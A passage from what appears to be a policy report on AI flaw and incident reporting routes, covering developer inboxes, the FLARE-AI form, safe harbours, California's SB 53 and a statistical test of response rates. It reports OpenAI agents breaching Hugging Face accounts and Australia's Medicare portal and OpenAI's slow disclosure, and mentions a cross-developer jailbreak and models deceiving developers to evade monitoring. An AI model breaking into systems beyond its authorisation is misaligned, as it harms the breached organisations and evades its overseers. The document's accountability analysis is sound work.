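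A determined outsider could write to the user-safety address anyway, but the people who read that inbox expect reports of jailbreaks and may not know who should receive a complaint about the company itself. Developers could fix this with little effort by adding a "safety framework" category to an existing form and sending those reports to someone who doesn't run the framework.

Suppliers' workers have a similar problem. Anthropic's vendor code covers labour and human rights and requires vendors to apply equivalent standards in their own supply chains, but the overview lists no hotline for the people those standards protect. OpenAI's Integrity Line is open to contractors, though its policy mentions suppliers only in the EU appendix.

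### A standard form and a shared route

Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting. A 2025 paper by Longpre and others had already found that such reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible between companies. The 2026 follow-up defines a *flaw* as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. By this definition, a flaw need not have hurt anyone.

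The follow-up identifies five gaps:

- **Routes are hard to find.** Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about the routes at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Scope is unclear.** Some forms take only security flaws and others only incidents, and two of OpenAI's routes may cover the same problem.
- **Forms ask for different things.** The longest has 53 fields and the shortest seven. Developers want to know the model's exact version and how the person reached it, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
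- **Reports stay where they arrive.** There is little evidence that developers pass them to competitors, even though one flaw can affect several companies' models.
- **Few forms give guidance on illegal material.** Keeping or sending evidence of child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, uses one form for every kind of flaw. The person reporting first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends. Otherwise, it requires six fields and offers up to 30, depending on the earlier answers.

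The person can then download the report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. In its policy, Anthropic instead asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately. Researchers are more likely to notify every affected company if they only have to submit one report.

By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report, which protects the reporter and limits what a data breach could expose. But without copies, it can't follow up with developers that don't answer or calculate how often developers reply. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws among companies, is better placed to do both.

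The evidence that reporting routes have gaps is stronger than the evidence that the proposed system would fix them. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine from developers, and had security researchers try early versions of the system on real flaws they had found. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

A form also can't protect researchers from being sued. Longpre and colleagues call for *safe harbours*, which protect people who look for flaws in good faith. Anthropic's policy contains one, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. The safe harbour covers research that follows the policy, which excludes adversarial testing of models, so someone who reports a jailbreak to the user-safety address can't be sure of being covered.

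Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a vulnerability until it gives written notice, with no deadline for that notice. The company says it wants only to coordinate timing and will never stop people from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Researchers could rely on these assurances more easily if they were allowed to publish after a fixed period.

### What happened when outsiders reported flaws

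Published accounts of attempts to use these routes contain little detail. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) describe reporting a jailbreak that affected models from several leading developers, both through bug bounties and by contacting the developers directly. Several developers never replied, and others said the problem was outside the scope of their bounties and suggested another channel.

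*Dark LLMs* doesn't name the companies or give dates or counts, so readers can't work out a response rate. It also doesn't say whether the silent companies received the message, or whether the other channels produced a better answer. The redirections are unsurprising, because bounties often exclude problems with a model's answers. But a company that knows the right address can forward the report itself, and each extra step makes an unpaid researcher more likely to give up.

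An outsider's findings can also lead a developer to act. In September 2026, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts in May. OpenAI said it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It is unclear which route he used, or whether OpenAI heard from him or from reporters. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders published them.

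### First contact in the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face couldn't have used a developer's reporting route during the attack on its systems from 11 to 13 July 2026, because it didn't know whose agents were responsible. On 16 July, it announced that it had contained an attack by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

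Fortune (2026) reports that on the weekend of 18 July OpenAI found evidence in its logs of its own role, and that it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. The contact came nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a slightly different account, based on a talk by OpenAI. It says that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, and realised it was responsible only when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. Neither account makes clear whom OpenAI contacted or how soon Hugging Face answered.

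A shared route would have let Hugging Face send one description of the attack to every major developer and ask each to check its logs. The route would still have worked only if OpenAI checked its logs.

The record of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, a government website for health statistics, is much fuller because ministers released almost 100 pages of messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) supplies most of the dates below, which are in Australian time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports when the breach became known to the signals directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency. The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays The Guardian's reporting.

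| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---:|
| An OpenAI agent gets into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's staff see the e-mail | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw and tells the signals directorate | 15 September | 4 days |
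| The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 7 days |

Most of the delay occurred at OpenAI, which took almost eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for sending its message to a public tip-off inbox. The inbox was a reasonable place to report a technical flaw, since the agency had set it up for that. But OpenAI was also admitting that its own agent had used the flaw to break in, so it should also have phoned someone senior. The agency's security centre worked round the clock, but staff checked the public inbox only once a day.

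Services Australia asked for details 12 days after the e-mail, so it would have met the two-week limit that Soltes set for his hotline inquiries. Two weeks may be acceptable for a question about company policy, but it is far too long for a report of a break-in. Developers and public agencies should publish a separate emergency contact that is staffed at all times, and assessors should test whether it responds within hours.

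### Reporting an incident to California

SB 53 gives outsiders a reporting route that no developer controls. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal through which developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The act requires the form to ask for the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it was connected with the developer's internal use of a model.

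The definition is narrow. An event qualifies only if it is one of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
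- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody was reported hurt in the Medicare case, so it would probably qualify only under the last heading. Services Australia could see what the agent did to the portal but not whether it had deceived OpenAI. Hugging Face would have had trouble answering even the question about internal use, because it didn't know which company's model was involved.

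The state also treats developers and members of the public differently when they report incidents. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and the act does not require it to acknowledge or answer reports from the public.

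From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The annual report need not include reports from the public that nobody has reviewed, and California's public records law exempts the public's reports from disclosure. The office could make the route much easier to assess by also publishing how many reports the public sent and how many its staff read.

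Under SB 53, a suspected breach of a safety framework isn't by itself a critical safety incident. The act makes a breach punishable by a fine, but only the attorney general can sue, and the act creates no procedure for outsiders to report a breach to the attorney general.

### A test that needs no consent

An assessor can test a developer's published reporting routes without its permission by sending genuine questions that are quick to answer. The assessor uses their real name and invents nothing, which avoids the deception in Soltes's tests. The questions should be ones that the developer's website doesn't answer, because otherwise an automatic reply could be mistaken for a considered one.

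| Route | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Contact for questions about the security policy | Does your promise not to sue cover someone who reports a jailbreak? |
| User-safety address | How soon do you usually reply to a report of an unsafe answer? |
| Contact in the report on a new model | Where can the public report a suspected breach of your safety framework? |
| Contact for suppliers | Can a supplier's employee report a breach of your vendor code, and to whom? |

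An assessor shouldn't send questions through bounty forms or California's portal, because the questions could delay real reports. The assessor can instead go through the steps and stop just before sending, as with hotline forms.

If the framework promises that an outside party will finish testing each model before its release, the assessor could also ask whether this happened for the latest model. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so a written answer would carry some legal weight. A cautious company may therefore decline to answer, and the assessor should record any refusal.

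The assessor scores each message by the five-step procedure for hotlines, with time limits on three of the steps. The assessor should be able to find the reporting route from the developer's home page within ten minutes. A receipt should arrive within three business days, as Anthropic promises for security reports, and a person should answer the question within 14 days.

A reply that only names another address counts as an acknowledgement but not an answer. If the company forwards the question to the right team and that team answers in time, the message passes both steps. The assessor can publish these results with the developers' names, because the questions contain no accusations and other people can send the same ones.

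#### What 12 answers out of 12 establish

Suppose the assessor sends 12 messages to one developer and receives 12 answers. The developer may still fail to answer some messages. If it fails with probability *p* each time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of 12 answers in a row is (1 − *p*)¹². The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

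(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A perfect score on the 12 messages is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 percent. A developer that ignored one message in ten would get a perfect score 28 percent of the time. If one of the 12 messages went unanswered, the upper limit would rise to about 34 percent. Reducing the limit to 10 percent would require 29 messages, and reducing it to 5 percent would require 59, all of them answered. These are the same numbers as for false time records.

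Messages sent to the same inbox in the same week aren't independent tests, because one person may answer them all or be away that week. The assessor should spread them over several months and, if possible, have different people send them. Otherwise, the assessor may learn little more from the 12 answers than from one or two.

If the 12 messages went to four developers, three to each, the 22 percent limit would apply only to the average failure rate across the four. Any one developer could answer all three messages and still plausibly have a failure rate of up to 63 percent.
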